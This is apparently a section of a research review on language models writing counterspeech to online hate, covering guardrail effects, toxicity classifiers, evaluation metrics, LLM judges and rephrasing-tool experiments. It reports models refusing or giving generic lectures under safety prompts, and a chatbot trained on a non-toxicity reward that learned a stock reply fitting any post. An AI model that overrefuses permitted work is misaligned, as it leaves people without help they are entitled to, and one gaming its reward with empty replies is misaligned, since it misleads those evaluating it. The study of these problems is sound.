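Published guidelines give little reason to refuse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, aims to make them useful and to prevent serious harm. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists its early-2025 rules, which include avoiding hateful content directed at protected groups and complying with requests to transform sensitive content. A calm reply that opposes a hateful post doesn't break the first rule, and the second seems to favour detoxifying rewrites.

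### Guardrails and weaker arguments

Guardrails, the training or instructions meant to keep a model's output safe, can weaken a reply even when the model doesn't refuse the task. In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) tested this with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, a small model from 2023. They chose it because it apparently had no safety training, so they could add or remove the guardrail as a short system prompt and change nothing else. The prompt contained instructions to be careful and respectful, avoid harmful or prejudiced content, and "promote fairness and positivity".

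The hateful messages came from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Bonaldi and colleagues took the 350 longest messages in an existing dataset and kept those with at least one premise and a conclusion. Adding 27 messages that they had partly modified brought the total to 227. The model received a tidied version of each argument, with the premises followed by "therefore" and the conclusion, and had to reply in at most two sentences. Some versions of the prompt included an instruction to focus on the weakest part of the argument, the hateful part, or the stereotype that the message implied.

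Seventeen volunteers gave 285 sets of ratings on scales from 1 to 5. Cogency, meaning the amount and logical correctness of the supporting arguments, averaged 3.04 with the guardrail and 3.38 without it (p = 0.017). With or without the guardrail, the replies were about equally informative and suitable in style. An automatic safety score was 0.989 with the guardrail and 0.985 without it, so the guardrail made almost no difference to safety in this task.

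One message claimed that no amount of aid would bring Black people into the "civilized world". With the guardrail, the model called this harmful and unethical, said that it ignored complex social factors, and ended with an appeal for a more just society. Without the guardrail, it replied that scientific evidence does not support the claim and that civilisation depends on culture, reason and cooperation. This second reply is not especially strong, and it mentions physical abilities, which the message had not. But it disputes the claim, while most of the guarded reply would fit any racist message.

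The gap was widest when the prompt did not say what to attack. Those replies averaged 2.78 with the guardrail and 3.53 without it. When the prompt named the implied stereotype, replies with the guardrail averaged 3.27. This suggests that telling the model which claim to answer can recover much of the lost strength without removing the guardrail. However, each combination had only about 36 ratings, and the improvement from 2.78 to 3.27 was not statistically significant.

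The experiment is better evidence about this prompt than about safety training in general. A model told to promote positivity may write "let's embrace" because of that instruction, and a guardrail with different wording might not have the same effect. Bonaldi and colleagues do not recommend removing guardrails. In their preliminary tests, the unguarded model gave unsafe answers to 64 of 113 harmful prompts, so the guardrail matters for other requests even if it adds little safety here.

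### How models respond when nobody asks for counterspeech

In *Decoding Hate*, Piot and Parapar (2025) gave seven models more than 26,000 hateful English sentences with no instructions. About 4,400 came from the CONAN collections and 22,168 from the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech dataset (DGHS), which has more slurs and slang. They ran Mistral 7B v0.1 twice, the second time with its developers' safety prompt.

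People then labelled the responses to 100 sentences from each dataset. Each cell in the table gives the percentage for CONAN, then the percentage for DGHS. "Other" combines follow-up remarks, changes of topic and neutral information.

| Model | Counterspeech | Hate speech | Declined | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1 / 27 | 80 / 56 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 17 |
| Vicuna 7B | 84 / 16 | 4 / 58 | 3 / 2 | 9 / 24 |
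| Llama 3 8B | 22 / 15 | 55 / 61 | 0 / 1 | 23 / 23 |
| Mistral 7B | 14 / 4 | 69 / 68 | 1 / 1 | 16 / 27 |
| Mistral 7B with safety prompt | 24 / 16 | 32 / 41 | 34 / 17 | 10 / 26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 96 / 67 | 0 / 7 | 2 / 13 | 2 / 13 |
| GPT-4 | 71 / 86 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 4 | 27 / 10 |
| Gemini Pro | 10 / 66 | 1 / 1 | 81 / 28 | 8 / 5 |

These percentages overstate how often the models write hate speech, because Piot and Parapar sampled only sentences for which a classifier had flagged at least one model's response as hateful. The result for Llama 2 is surprising, since a smaller version often declined in Hong and colleagues' experiment. With no instruction, the larger model may have continued the hateful text instead of replying to it.

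GPT-4 and Gemini Pro both almost never wrote hateful replies, but on CONAN, Gemini Pro mostly declined to respond while GPT-4 mostly argued back. However, 27% of GPT-4's responses there were follow-ups, which continue the conversation without opposing the hatred. A friendly question about a racist story, for example, is polite and relevant, but the story's author may take it as interest or agreement.

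Explicitly instructing the models to write counterspeech greatly increased its share on the same samples, to 100% and 95% for Llama 2 and to 93% and 100% for Mistral. For Mistral, this worked far better than the general safety prompt, which had reduced hate speech but often led the model to refuse instead.

Up to 4% of the instructed replies in each sample were "misconceptions", in which the model missed the hatred and left it unchallenged. One post said that women shouldn't complain about housework and that men should provide. The model replied that everyone has their own responsibilities and should be able to express their feelings. This reply is polite, but it accepts the division of roles that a counterspeech reply should question.

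Politely worded hatred is easier to miss. Piot and Parapar rewrote 100 CONAN posts in courteous language while keeping their hateful meaning. Their classifier flagged 75% of the originals but only 17% of the polite versions. When told to write counterspeech to the polite versions, Llama 2 did so 99% of the time and Mistral 93%. However, 5% of Mistral's replies endorsed the hateful message.

### The case for not replying

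Sometimes silence is better than any reply a model could write. On a platform that promotes busy threads, a reply may give the attacker a larger audience. It can also prolong the quarrel, and some attackers in Song and colleagues' Reddit data came back with more hate.

Models also make mistakes in public. Nath and colleagues warn that automated counterspeech may fail to convey the intended meaning. In one of Piot and Parapar's examples, a post complained about the MOBO Awards, whose name stands for Music of Black Origin. The model replied that the name actually meant "Mobile Original Beatbox Operator", an error the attacker could easily point out. Even an accurate reply from a machine may be unwelcome if the person under attack wanted support from other members.

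These are good reasons to decide case by case and have a person check what the model writes. Bonaldi and colleagues say such systems should never work autonomously, and Hong and colleagues considered it arguably unethical to post their generated replies in live conversations. But a draft that a person reads and discards gives the attacker no attention and misleads nobody. If the model refuses, that person has to write the reply alone or give up.

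Silence also has drawbacks, since the target gets no support and bystanders see the claim go unanswered. Piot and Parapar do not settle whether stopping or countering is better in general, though they treat counterspeech as the ideal outcome.

Even if silence is often the right choice, a model's refusals are a poor guide to when to stay silent. The case for silence depends on who is watching, whether the facts are certain and whether the target wants help, but models refuse according to how toxic the post is and which group it names. A widely read post that uses slurs and makes an easily disproved claim about immigrants is a good candidate for a reply, but the slurs and the subject make a refusal more likely.

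## Do automatic scores and human raters agree on a good reply?

Researchers need more than a toxicity score to recognise a good reply, because a lecture that would fit any hateful post gets an almost perfect score. The automatic measures they use agree poorly with human raters. In a study with almost 4,800 raters, people preferred the versions of a system that the automatic ranking had placed lowest. But raters often disagree with each other, and they can only guess how a reply would affect the person who receives it.

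### Three uses of a toxicity score

Researchers can apply a toxicity score to the reply, to the rest of the thread, or to the toxic poster's later comments. Generation experiments mostly score the reply, because it is the only one of the three that exists before anyone posts it. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), a survey, found only one study that had evaluated generated counterspeech by how it performed in use.

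Suppose a forum posts "Please keep the discussion friendly" under 100 randomly chosen toxic comments and leaves another 100 unanswered. The results could look like this.

| Measure | With the stock reply | Without a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score of the reply | 0.02 | – |
| Toxic share of later comments in the thread | 30% | 30% |
| Toxic share of the authors' comments in the next month | 12% | 12% |

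The reply is nearly perfect by the first measure and has no effect on the other two. Conversely, "That's a stupid way to read the budget, the pool stays open until 2030" might get a poor score of 0.8 on the first measure and still settle the argument.

Training can push a model towards such stock replies. In *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser (2024) trained BlenderBot, a 90-million-parameter chatbot, with a reward of +1 for a non-toxic reply and −1 for a toxic one. The share of toxic replies to provocative comments from the forum 4chan fell from 24% to 5%, and an automatic coherence score rose slightly. The best results usually came after 10 to 20 rounds of training. With more training, the replies depended less on the input, and the model kept writing variations on "I'm not sure what you're talking about,"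 a reply that fits any post and earns the full reward.

### What toxicity classifiers get wrong

A toxicity score of 0.7 does not mean that a comment has a 70% chance of being toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective API's scores on data in which half the comments were toxic, a much larger share than on most forums. Suppose that the score s were an exact probability on such data, and that a share q of a forum's comments were toxic. The real probability would then be

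p = sq / (sq + (1 − s)(1 − q))

With s = 0.7 and q = 0.05, p is only 0.11. Researchers also have to choose the threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. Aleksandric and colleagues used 0.7 for Twitter, while Cima and colleagues used 0.5 for Reddit and so counted milder comments as toxic.

Perspective API scores only the first 501 characters of each text, without the conversation around it. One comment that passed the 0.5 threshold was a cheerful apology for having forgotten about "that idiot". In reply, the model in Cima and colleagues' study asked the commenter not to use derogatory language about the residents of Saskatchewan. The reply is civil and seems to refer to the earlier conversation, but there was probably little hostility to calm.

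The classifier's biases matter especially for counterspeech. Hartmann and colleagues cite tests in which Perspective API scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, and others in which it flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often. It scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 for toxicity and the same insult in English 0.97. It has also labelled counterspeech as hateful. A system that picks the draft with the lowest score will therefore tend to reject drafts that use some dialects or name some groups, even though a reply that defends a group usually has to name it.

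Perspective API scores from different years may not be comparable, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Some projects also used Perspective API both to label a model's training data and to score its output, so a model that had learned the classifier's mistakes would score well.

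Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on comments from three Jigsaw competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its drawbacks include sensitivity to swear words and support for only seven languages, compared with 18 for Perspective API.

Perspective API will close at the end of December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will help researchers check old results but not score new replies.

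None of the replacements fixes all of these problems. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories, but the company can change the underlying model without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open models, classify texts according to a written policy, so their definition of toxicity depends on who writes the policy. Users on the support forum of Discourse, which makes forum software, recommend switching to general language models. These models can take the conversation into account, but researchers would have to publish the prompt and model version for anyone to repeat the measurement.

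### Relevance as word overlap

Many researchers measure relevance by comparing a reply with another text. ROUGE, in its simplest version, counts the words that the two texts share. P is the share of the reply's words that also appear in the other text, R is the share of the other text's words that appear in the reply, and the score is

F = 2PR / (P + R)

BLEU, described earlier, counts matches as a proportion of the reply and penalizes replies that are too short. BERTScore also takes meaning into account. It uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the surrounding sentence. It then pairs each word with the word in the other text that has the most similar embedding, so "migrants" can match "immigrants".

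The other text may be a reply that a person wrote, as in the tests of CounterGeDi, or the toxic post itself, as in Cima and colleagues' study. Overlap with the toxic post is a particularly poor goal. One example is the post "Immigrants take our jobs" with three possible replies.

| Reply | Words shared with the post | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| "Immigrants take our jobs, sadly" | 4 | 0.89 |
| "Newcomers fill vacancies and open businesses too" | 0 | 0 |
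| "Please be kind" | 0 | 0 |

The reply that agrees with the post scores highest, and the one that disputes it scores no better than the platitude. BERTScore would probably rate the second reply above the third, but it would still rate the first highest, because a near copy of a text gets the highest similarity score.

Comparing a reply with a human-written one avoids this problem but creates another, since a post can have many good answers with few words in common. *CSEval* (Hengle, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which traditional metrics give a lower score to the more relevant of two replies, which addresses the prejudice that the post implies. Damo and colleagues compared BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and a similar metric, METEOR, with their participants' ratings of relevance, factuality, cogency and correctness, and found no statistically significant correspondence. Their test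 used only ten hateful posts and some of the associations were moderate, so a weak link may exist.

### An automatic ranking and two groups of raters

Cima and colleagues (2026) used automatic measures to rank 36 versions of a system, then asked people to rate replies from seven of them. In an earlier account, *Contextualized Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2025) emphasised that contextualized replies can outperform generic ones "without compromising other characteristics". The 2026 paper adds an analysis of failures and focuses more on the versions that made replies worse.

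The researchers collected 128 toxic comments from 35 threads in five subreddits about American politics. Most of the comments were obscene or insulting, and two-thirds came from r/politics. Each version of Llama 2 13B wrote one reply to every comment, for a total of 4,608 replies. The prompt began "You are a moderator of a subreddit" and asked for a brief, respectful response.

The versions differed in whether they used context from the thread or the author's history, and in their fine-tuning, which used one or more of three datasets. The first, MultiCONAN, pairs hateful texts with replies that argue against them. The second contains replies that crowd workers wrote for Reddit conversations, and the third contains ordinary exchanges from the five political subreddits.

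Seven automatic measures produced the ranking. Four covered toxicity, readability, the variety of the replies, and word overlap with the toxic comment. Two more measured how closely a reply resembled the author's earlier posts in vocabulary and style. The last, "adaptation", measured how much a reply differed from the one the unmodified model wrote without context.

Several of these are doubtful goals. A reply can differ from the unmodified model's because it is better or because it makes no sense. Sharing the commenter's vocabulary is not obviously good when the commenter has just insulted someone. The readability formula gives better scores to shorter sentences regardless of their content.

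For the human test, Cima and colleagues chose the highest- and lowest-ranked versions from each of three groups: those adapting replies to the forum or thread, those personalising them to the author, and those doing both. They added the unmodified model without context as a baseline. From each of the seven versions, they took the 20 replies closest to that version's average on the automatic measures.

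One group of 2,444 people saw only the toxic comment and the reply. Another 2,353 also saw the subreddit's name, the previous message and a summary of the author's posts. Everyone rated 14 replies from 1 to 5 for relevance, adequacy, truthfulness, how artificial they seemed, and how likely they were to persuade the author or make the wider conversation civil again.

#### What the raters preferred

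The raters preferred the unmodified model with thread context to any of the fine-tuned versions. In the first group, giving the model both the preceding messages and the author's history significantly improved ratings of its adequacy and its ability to persuade the author. In the second group, raters judged the version with only the preceding messages significantly better than the baseline at persuading the author, but most of the other gains were not significant. Raters judged all four fine-tuned versions worse than the baseline on everything except artificiality, where they found the fine-tuned versions more human.

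The automatic measures had favoured the opposite versions. To compare rankings, Cima and colleagues used Kendall's correlation,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Seven versions form 21 pairs. The automatic ranking agreed with the first group on 10 pairs and disagreed on 11, which gives τ = −0.05. It agreed with the second group on only 6 and disagreed on 15, for τ = −0.43. The two groups of people agreed with each other on 17 pairs (τ = 0.62).

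Seven versions are too few to establish that the automatic ranking tends to run opposite to the human one. Two random orderings of seven items will have a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.43 about 24% of the time. With BERTScore in place of ROUGE, the correlation with the second group was −0.71, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, but this was one of several comparisons. Four of the seven versions were fine-tuned and three were not, so much of the result depends on the fact that the automatic measures gave fine-tuned versions higher scores and people did not.

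#### How much the ratings can support

The raters hardly agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.004, barely above chance, and two people gave a reply the same rating only 29% of the time. If alpha is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the replies, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the replies would typically differ by about √0.004 ≈ 0.06 points on a five-point scale.

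Differences that small can still be statistically significant with thousands of ratings per version. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence of which versions people prefer on average, but poor evidence that any one person would notice the improvement. Careless answers may explain some of the disagreement, although Cima and colleagues excluded people who answered too fast, failed control questions or gave every reply the same rating.

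The question about persuasion has a more basic limit. Raters judged whether a reply would persuade somebody else, and nobody asked the people who wrote the toxic comments. In the second group, a question about whether the reply was personalised may also have revealed to raters what the researchers hoped to find.

Angry replies seemed significantly less persuasive than others, and replies expressing trust or anticipation did best. Joyful replies also did relatively badly, perhaps because cheerfulness seems out of place after an insult. Steering a model towards positive emotions can therefore go too far.

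### Why the fine-tuned versions did badly

Cima and colleagues then checked all 128 replies from each of the seven versions for obvious faults. They called a reply "degenerate" if it had fewer than ten tokens, broke off early, or copied at least eight words in a row from the toxic comment. They called it "unframed" if it lacked signs of a moderating stance, such as an appeal to shared norms or a direct request to the author.

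| Version | Toxic | Degenerate | No moderating stance | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 56 |
| With preceding messages | 0% | 0% | 0% | 59 |
| With preceding messages and author's history | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 74 |
| Fine-tuned on MultiCONAN and Reddit | 13.3% | 26.6% | 80.5% | 19 |
| Fine-tuned on crowd-written replies, with history | 5.5% | 27.3% | 35.9% | 12 |
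| Fine-tuned on MultiCONAN and crowd-written replies, with history | 3.1% | 19.5% | 65.6% | 14 |
| Fine-tuned on MultiCONAN and Reddit, with preceding messages and history | 8.6% | 40.6% | 90.6% | 17 |

The last version scored among the best on the automatic measures. In response to a comment about the slogans "red tide" and "blue wave", it generated "I think it's more about the color than anything else." This reply is polite, on topic and much like a real Reddit comment, but it does nothing to calm or challenge anyone.

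The raters saw only replies close to each version's average. This selection excluded every reply above the toxicity threshold, so the human ratings probably make the fine-tuned versions look better than they are.

#### Which training data caused which fault

To separate the causes, Cima and colleagues used regressions that estimate odds ratios. If a fault has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and an odds ratio is the number by which a factor multiplies those odds. Fine-tuning on Reddit exchanges had an odds ratio of 4.7 for toxic replies, which would raise a 2% rate to about 9%. This is probably because 19% of the Reddit exchanges exceeded the toxicity threshold, compared with 5% of MultiCONAN. The model was never trained on Reddit without MultiCONAN, so the odds ratio measures the effect of adding Reddit exchanges to MultiCONAN.

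There is little evidence for another possible explanation, that the author's history made the model imitate the author's insults. Among versions with Reddit fine-tuning, 7.6% of replies were toxic when the prompt included the history and 9.9% when it didn't.

Fine-tuning on MultiCONAN was the main reason replies lacked a moderating stance, with an odds ratio of 7.3, compared with 2.1 for fine-tuning on Reddit. If 20% of replies lacked the stance before, an odds ratio of 7.3 would raise that to about 65%. Given the same messages and history, the unmodified model always took a moderating stance, while the fine-tuned model failed to do so for 116 of the 128 comments, so the amount of context in the prompt was not the cause.

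However, lacking a moderating stance is not always a fault. MultiCONAN's replies typically rebut a claim without addressing the person who made it. "Most people who move here find work within a year" would count as unframed, but it might be a better answer to a claim about immigrants than a request for respect. The measure scores how much a reply sounds like a moderator, as the prompt specified, rather than how good its argument is.

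Human raters judged unframed replies less adequate. They may have favored replies that sounded like moderation, the unmodified model's longer replies, or both. That model's replies were three to six times as long as the fine-tuned ones, and 90% of them contained at least one stock moderation phrase. Cima and colleagues showed that longer fine-tuned replies also tended to lack a moderating stance, but they did not show that length had no effect on the ratings.

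Putting context in the prompt is therefore safer than putting it in the training data, at least for a model of this kind. Qwen3 8B, a newer and smaller model, did better than Llama 2 on only some of the automatic measures, and people did not rate its replies.

### Sounding human

Fine-tuning did make the replies sound more human in another experiment. Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech*, compared 54,136 replies by Llama 2 with 14,973 by Reddit users and 14,208 by crowd workers. They generated the Llama 2 replies in four ways and trained classifiers to distinguish them from the human replies. Two research assistants attempted the same task with 100 replies from each source. The table gives F1 scores, where a lower score means the replies looked more human.

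| Method | Classifier | Research assistants |
|---|---|---|
| One reply from a prompt | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Best of several replies | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning towards a predicted outcome | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.55 |

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. The assistants could recognise almost everything except the fine-tuned replies, where they did little better than guess. They still agreed with each other on 94% of the cases in that test, so they must have relied on the same misleading clues.

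Some replies by paid crowd workers also looked artificial. Song and colleagues quote "Use of such language or words is not acceptable," which would fit thousands of posts. A model that learns from such replies can sound like an automated notice even when it imitates the workers' writing exactly.

The assistants also rated politeness and specificity, or how closely a reply fits its context and the topic of the hateful post. The reinforcement learning method, which Song and colleagues took from Hong and colleagues, produced the most polite but least specific replies, with a median specificity of 1.5 out of 5. Prompted replies had a median of about 3. Fine-tuned replies mostly scored between 3 and 4 and were also more polite than the best-of-several replies. Reddit users' own replies were often very specific, but they were less polite than the crowd workers' and the models'.

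Song and colleagues argue that human-like counterspeech tends to be more effective, but Cima and colleagues' raters found the more human-like versions less adequate and less persuasive. The two results are compatible if readers value a human voice only when the reply also deals with the insult. Song and colleagues fine-tuned their model on counterspeech, whereas Cima and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary Reddit conversation.

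### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use a language model as a judge to grade replies. The model receives the hateful post, the reply and a definition of the quality being graded, and returns a score or picks the better of two replies. Unlike ROUGE, it can recognise a good answer that shares no words with the post. Hengle and colleagues found that a judge with instructions calibrated on expert ratings agreed with people better than ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore did.

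Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, tested 12 open models as judges. They used 1,400 pairs of hateful posts and human-written replies that experts had scored for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. In a version that gives partial credit for near misses, the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached only 0.19, and that was for coherence. The correlation between its ranking of the replies and the experts' was 0.42.

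Part of the gap may arise because the experts graded more strictly than the model judges. The experts gave 95% of the replies a 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence, which here meant having specific arguments against the hateful post. A judge that is more generous to every reply will have a low kappa even if it ranks them sensibly. Alali and colleagues found some evidence for this when they used Qwen 2.5 72B's scores to pick the better of two replies to the same post. Kappa was 0.35 with this method and 0.25 when the model compared the two replies directly.

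The judges agreed with each other much more than with the experts. On pairs of replies, two of them reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but neither exceeded 0.21 with the experts. This is a concern for studies such as *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), which used three small models as judges and checked their scores against each other. If the judges all give higher scores to a certain style, their agreement will be high whether or not people like that style.

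Alali and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. The experts scored each reply on a scale, so the "better" reply in each pair came from comparing two scores, not from a direct comparison of the replies.

#### Ranking systems is easier than grading replies

A judge that often misjudges single replies can still identify the better system, because averaging cancels out many of its errors. In *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2024) used a model called JudgeLM to compare replies from different systems in a series of tournaments. According to Alali and colleagues, the resulting ranking correlated strongly with human preferences.

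Errors cancel only if they affect all systems about equally. *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation* (Zheng, Ross and Magdy, 2026) tested this with classifiers that detect how a reply counters hate, such as by denouncing it, giving facts or showing empathy. The classifiers ranked six language models by how well they followed instructions to use each approach, and two experts ranked the same models by hand.

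Classifiers and human raters ranked the models almost identically for denouncing (τ = 0.97). Their rankings were also close for giving facts and for pointing out hypocrisy (both 0.87), but the agreement was not statistically significant for empathy or for the reply's attitude towards the hateful speaker. F1, the usual measure of a classifier's accuracy, did not predict how well the rankings would agree. The hypocrisy classifier ranked the models well with an F1 of only 0.64, while the empathy classifier ranked them unreliably despite an F1 of 0.81. Zheng and colleagues recommend checking a classifier's ranking against a human one before using the classifier to compare systems.

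This advice would have helped in Cima and colleagues' study, where the automatic measures all seem to have given higher scores to short replies that differed from the baseline. Averaging over more replies would not have removed that bias. The advice also applies to outcome classifiers, since Hong and colleagues' raters saw little of the improvement that the classifier predicted.

### When low toxicity and relevance conflict

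A system must trade off low toxicity against relevance only when its replies are already the best it can write. A rude, off-topic reply can improve in both respects. The average scores of some of Cima and colleagues' versions show both situations.

| Version | Toxicity | Word overlap with the toxic comment |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.050 | 0.117 |
| With preceding messages | 0.040 | 0.120 |
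| Fine-tuned on MultiCONAN | 0.119 | 0.129 |
| Fine-tuned on MultiCONAN and Reddit | 0.176 | 0.181 |
| Fine-tuned on MultiCONAN and crowd-written replies | 0.285 | 0.086 |

Adding Reddit exchanges to MultiCONAN raised overlap but also toxicity. Adding crowd-written replies instead raised toxicity and lowered overlap. Giving the unmodified model the preceding messages slightly improved both measures. Across all the versions, the correlation between average toxicity and average overlap is only about −0.1, so these data show no general trade-off between low toxicity and high overlap. However, overlap is a poor measure of relevance, and a better one might give a different result.

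Part of the conflict comes from the classifiers, which can rate a reply as more toxic because it names the group it defends. A system that chooses "Let's be kind" for that reason gets a lower toxicity score but a less relevant reply, and people may not see any difference in toxicity.

Some of the conflict between specificity and politeness is real. Reddit users' replies in Song and colleagues' study were often specific and impolite, perhaps because someone who takes an accusation seriously is also likely to be angry about it. Rewarding a model for calm outcomes can instead make its replies polite but vague. In the same study, the most polite method was the least specific. These results don't mean that a specific reply has to be rude, but a system needs some signal for relevance to keep its replies on the subject.

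Replies improve on both goals when the guidance gives the model something relevant to say. A person's draft can do this. In Bose and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT's rephrasing raised ratings for both constructiveness and relevance. Examples of good counterspeech can do it too, which probably explains why the replies Song and colleagues produced through fine-tuning were fairly polite as well as specific.

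It therefore makes more sense to set a limit on toxicity than to minimise it. Once a reply is civil enough, a further drop in toxicity from 0.05 to 0.02 is almost useless for judging its quality, and the choice between replies should depend on whether they answer the post. A limit is not enough on its own, however. Cima and colleagues note that a toxicity filter would catch the 8–13% of replies from their Reddit-trained versions that were harmful, but let through the 80–90% that made no attempt to moderate.

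## Experiments that suggest calmer wording to the writer

A model can also suggest calmer wording to someone about to post, who decides whether to use it. This avoids two weaknesses of generated counterspeech, because the writer has already drafted a point and can reject any rewording that loses it. Researchers have tried this in live conversations, most recently in 2025 and 2026.

### Rephrasing during an argument about guns

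In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues had 1,574 Americans discuss gun regulation online (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023). They paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who thought the laws were about right or too strict. In randomly chosen pairs, one person received suggestions from GPT-3, the model family that preceded ChatGPT.

The software made suggestions on that person's first message of more than four words and on every other turn after that, whether or not the message was rude. Each time, it held the message back and showed three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's view without agreeing (for example, "I can see you care a lot about this issue"), and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit the text, or send the original.

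Writers accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time, though the exact totals are less certain. Argyle and colleagues report 1,798 acceptances but analyse "all 899" replaced messages, exactly half as many. The group sizes imply only about 1,300 prompts, so the larger total probably counts each acceptance twice, which wouldn't change the rate.

The suggestions improved the conversation mainly for the other person. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected than people in comparable conversations without the tool. They also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", the willingness to let political opponents express and argue for their views. In conversations with all four planned prompts, the difference in reciprocity was about 6 points. The people who received the suggestions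 did not report better conversations, but their reciprocity rose by nearly as much as their partners'.

Views on gun policy changed no more than in the control group, which suggests that the tool improved the conversations without making them more persuasive. Nearly three months later, there was no sign of a lasting effect.

Only 44% of participants were in conversations that reached the full length. Comparing these conversations with control conversations of the same length is fair only if the suggestions did not affect who stayed, and several checks supported that assumption. A bigger limitation is that the conversations were probably quite friendly already, since every group's average quality rating was above 0.75, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment is therefore good evidence about ordinary disagreement but weaker evidence about people who are insulting each other.

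The accepted versions contained more hedging, positive emotion and expressions of agreement than the originals, while the mix of topics stayed the same. But a message can still be about background checks and contain concessions its author doesn't believe. The topic analysis would not detect these, so the main protection against this was the writer's own judgement.

### Suggestions that take the listener into account

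The developer's instructions to the model can matter as much as the decision to offer help. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) tested two kinds of suggestions from GPT-4o in July and August 2025. Participants discussed a controversial topic in groups of three or four for four three-minute rounds, and could change groups after each round. A new suggestion appeared whenever someone in the group posted.

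In some sessions, the model received only the participant's own stance, with instructions to emphasise it firmly, "even if it is divisive". In others, it also received the other members' stances, with instructions to acknowledge their points and look for common ground. The researchers call this version relational assistance. One of its suggestions combined concern for children's safety with the remark that migrants can enrich a community.

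With relational assistance, messages were more positive and polite and less toxic by automatic measures. Even the messages participants wrote themselves were more positive than in sessions without help. The groups also became more mixed, as the correlation between group members' opinions fell by 0.135 on a scale from −1 to 1. The firm version increased the number of messages by up to 38% and widened the difference in opinion between groups, although its messages were also slightly more positive than those written without help.

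In May 2026, Huq and colleagues tested whether people needed the model. Another 154 participants saw only a permanent reminder to acknowledge others' points and use a cooperative tone. Their messages became more positive, but only about a quarter as much as with relational assistance, and the groups did not become more mixed. Ready-made sentences seem to help more than advice. However, the reminder sessions took place nine months after the others, so differences between the participants may explain part of the gap.

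A quarter of the participants with relational assistance never used a suggestion. Those who relied on suggestions most also posted the most, so 37% of all messages came from the model. This means a few enthusiastic users can change the tone of a group.

### Warnings that leave the rewriting to the person

Software can also warn writers without giving them any new words. Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022), in *Thread With Caution*, built ConvoWizard, a browser extension for the Reddit debating forum Change My View. It does not write text. It forecasts whether the next comment will be uncivil from the comments so far:

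risk = P(cₙ₊₁ is uncivil | c₁, …, cₙ)

If the risk is above 0.55 when someone clicks "reply", a red box warns of tension. Every five seconds, the software adds the unfinished draft to the conversation and recalculates the risk. A second box turns red if the draft raises the risk, or green if it lowers the risk in a conversation that was already tense.

Forty-seven volunteers completed a month-long trial and a survey. Fourteen then completed a two-month experiment in which the software randomly showed or hid the warnings for each discussion. Chang and colleagues compared 334 pairs of replies, matching each reply written with the tool to one the same person wrote without it at a similar level of risk.

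In tense conversations, people took 9% longer over their replies when they saw warnings (190 seconds instead of 174). Questions made up 20% of their sentences, compared with 15% without warnings. The risk score tended to fall as people wrote with warnings and rise as they wrote without them, but both correlations were tiny (−0.06 and 0.05).

Participants could see the score and work to lower it, so a falling score doesn't necessarily mean a calmer reply. One participant said they avoided words such as "you" whether or not they were being confrontational. The researchers also didn't measure how other people responded to the replies.

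In the survey, 54% of respondents said the warnings had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted, but 62% said false alarms were common. One participant complained of having to rethink a whole statement without learning why the new version was better. A suggested wording would at least have shown that participant one way to fix the problem.

#### Twitter's prompt before posting

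Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), who all worked for Twitter at the time, tested an even simpler message in a much larger experiment. *Reconsidering Tweets* covers 219,052 Twitter users over six weeks in early 2021. When users in one half of the sample tried to send a reply that a classifier flagged as offensive, Twitter asked whether they wanted to review it first. They could edit it, delete it or send it anyway.

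Writers sent 69% of these replies unchanged, revised 22% and deleted 9%. The researchers examined 100 of the revised replies and found that 37 had become less offensive, 23 had not really changed and three had become worse. In another 18, the writer had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks.

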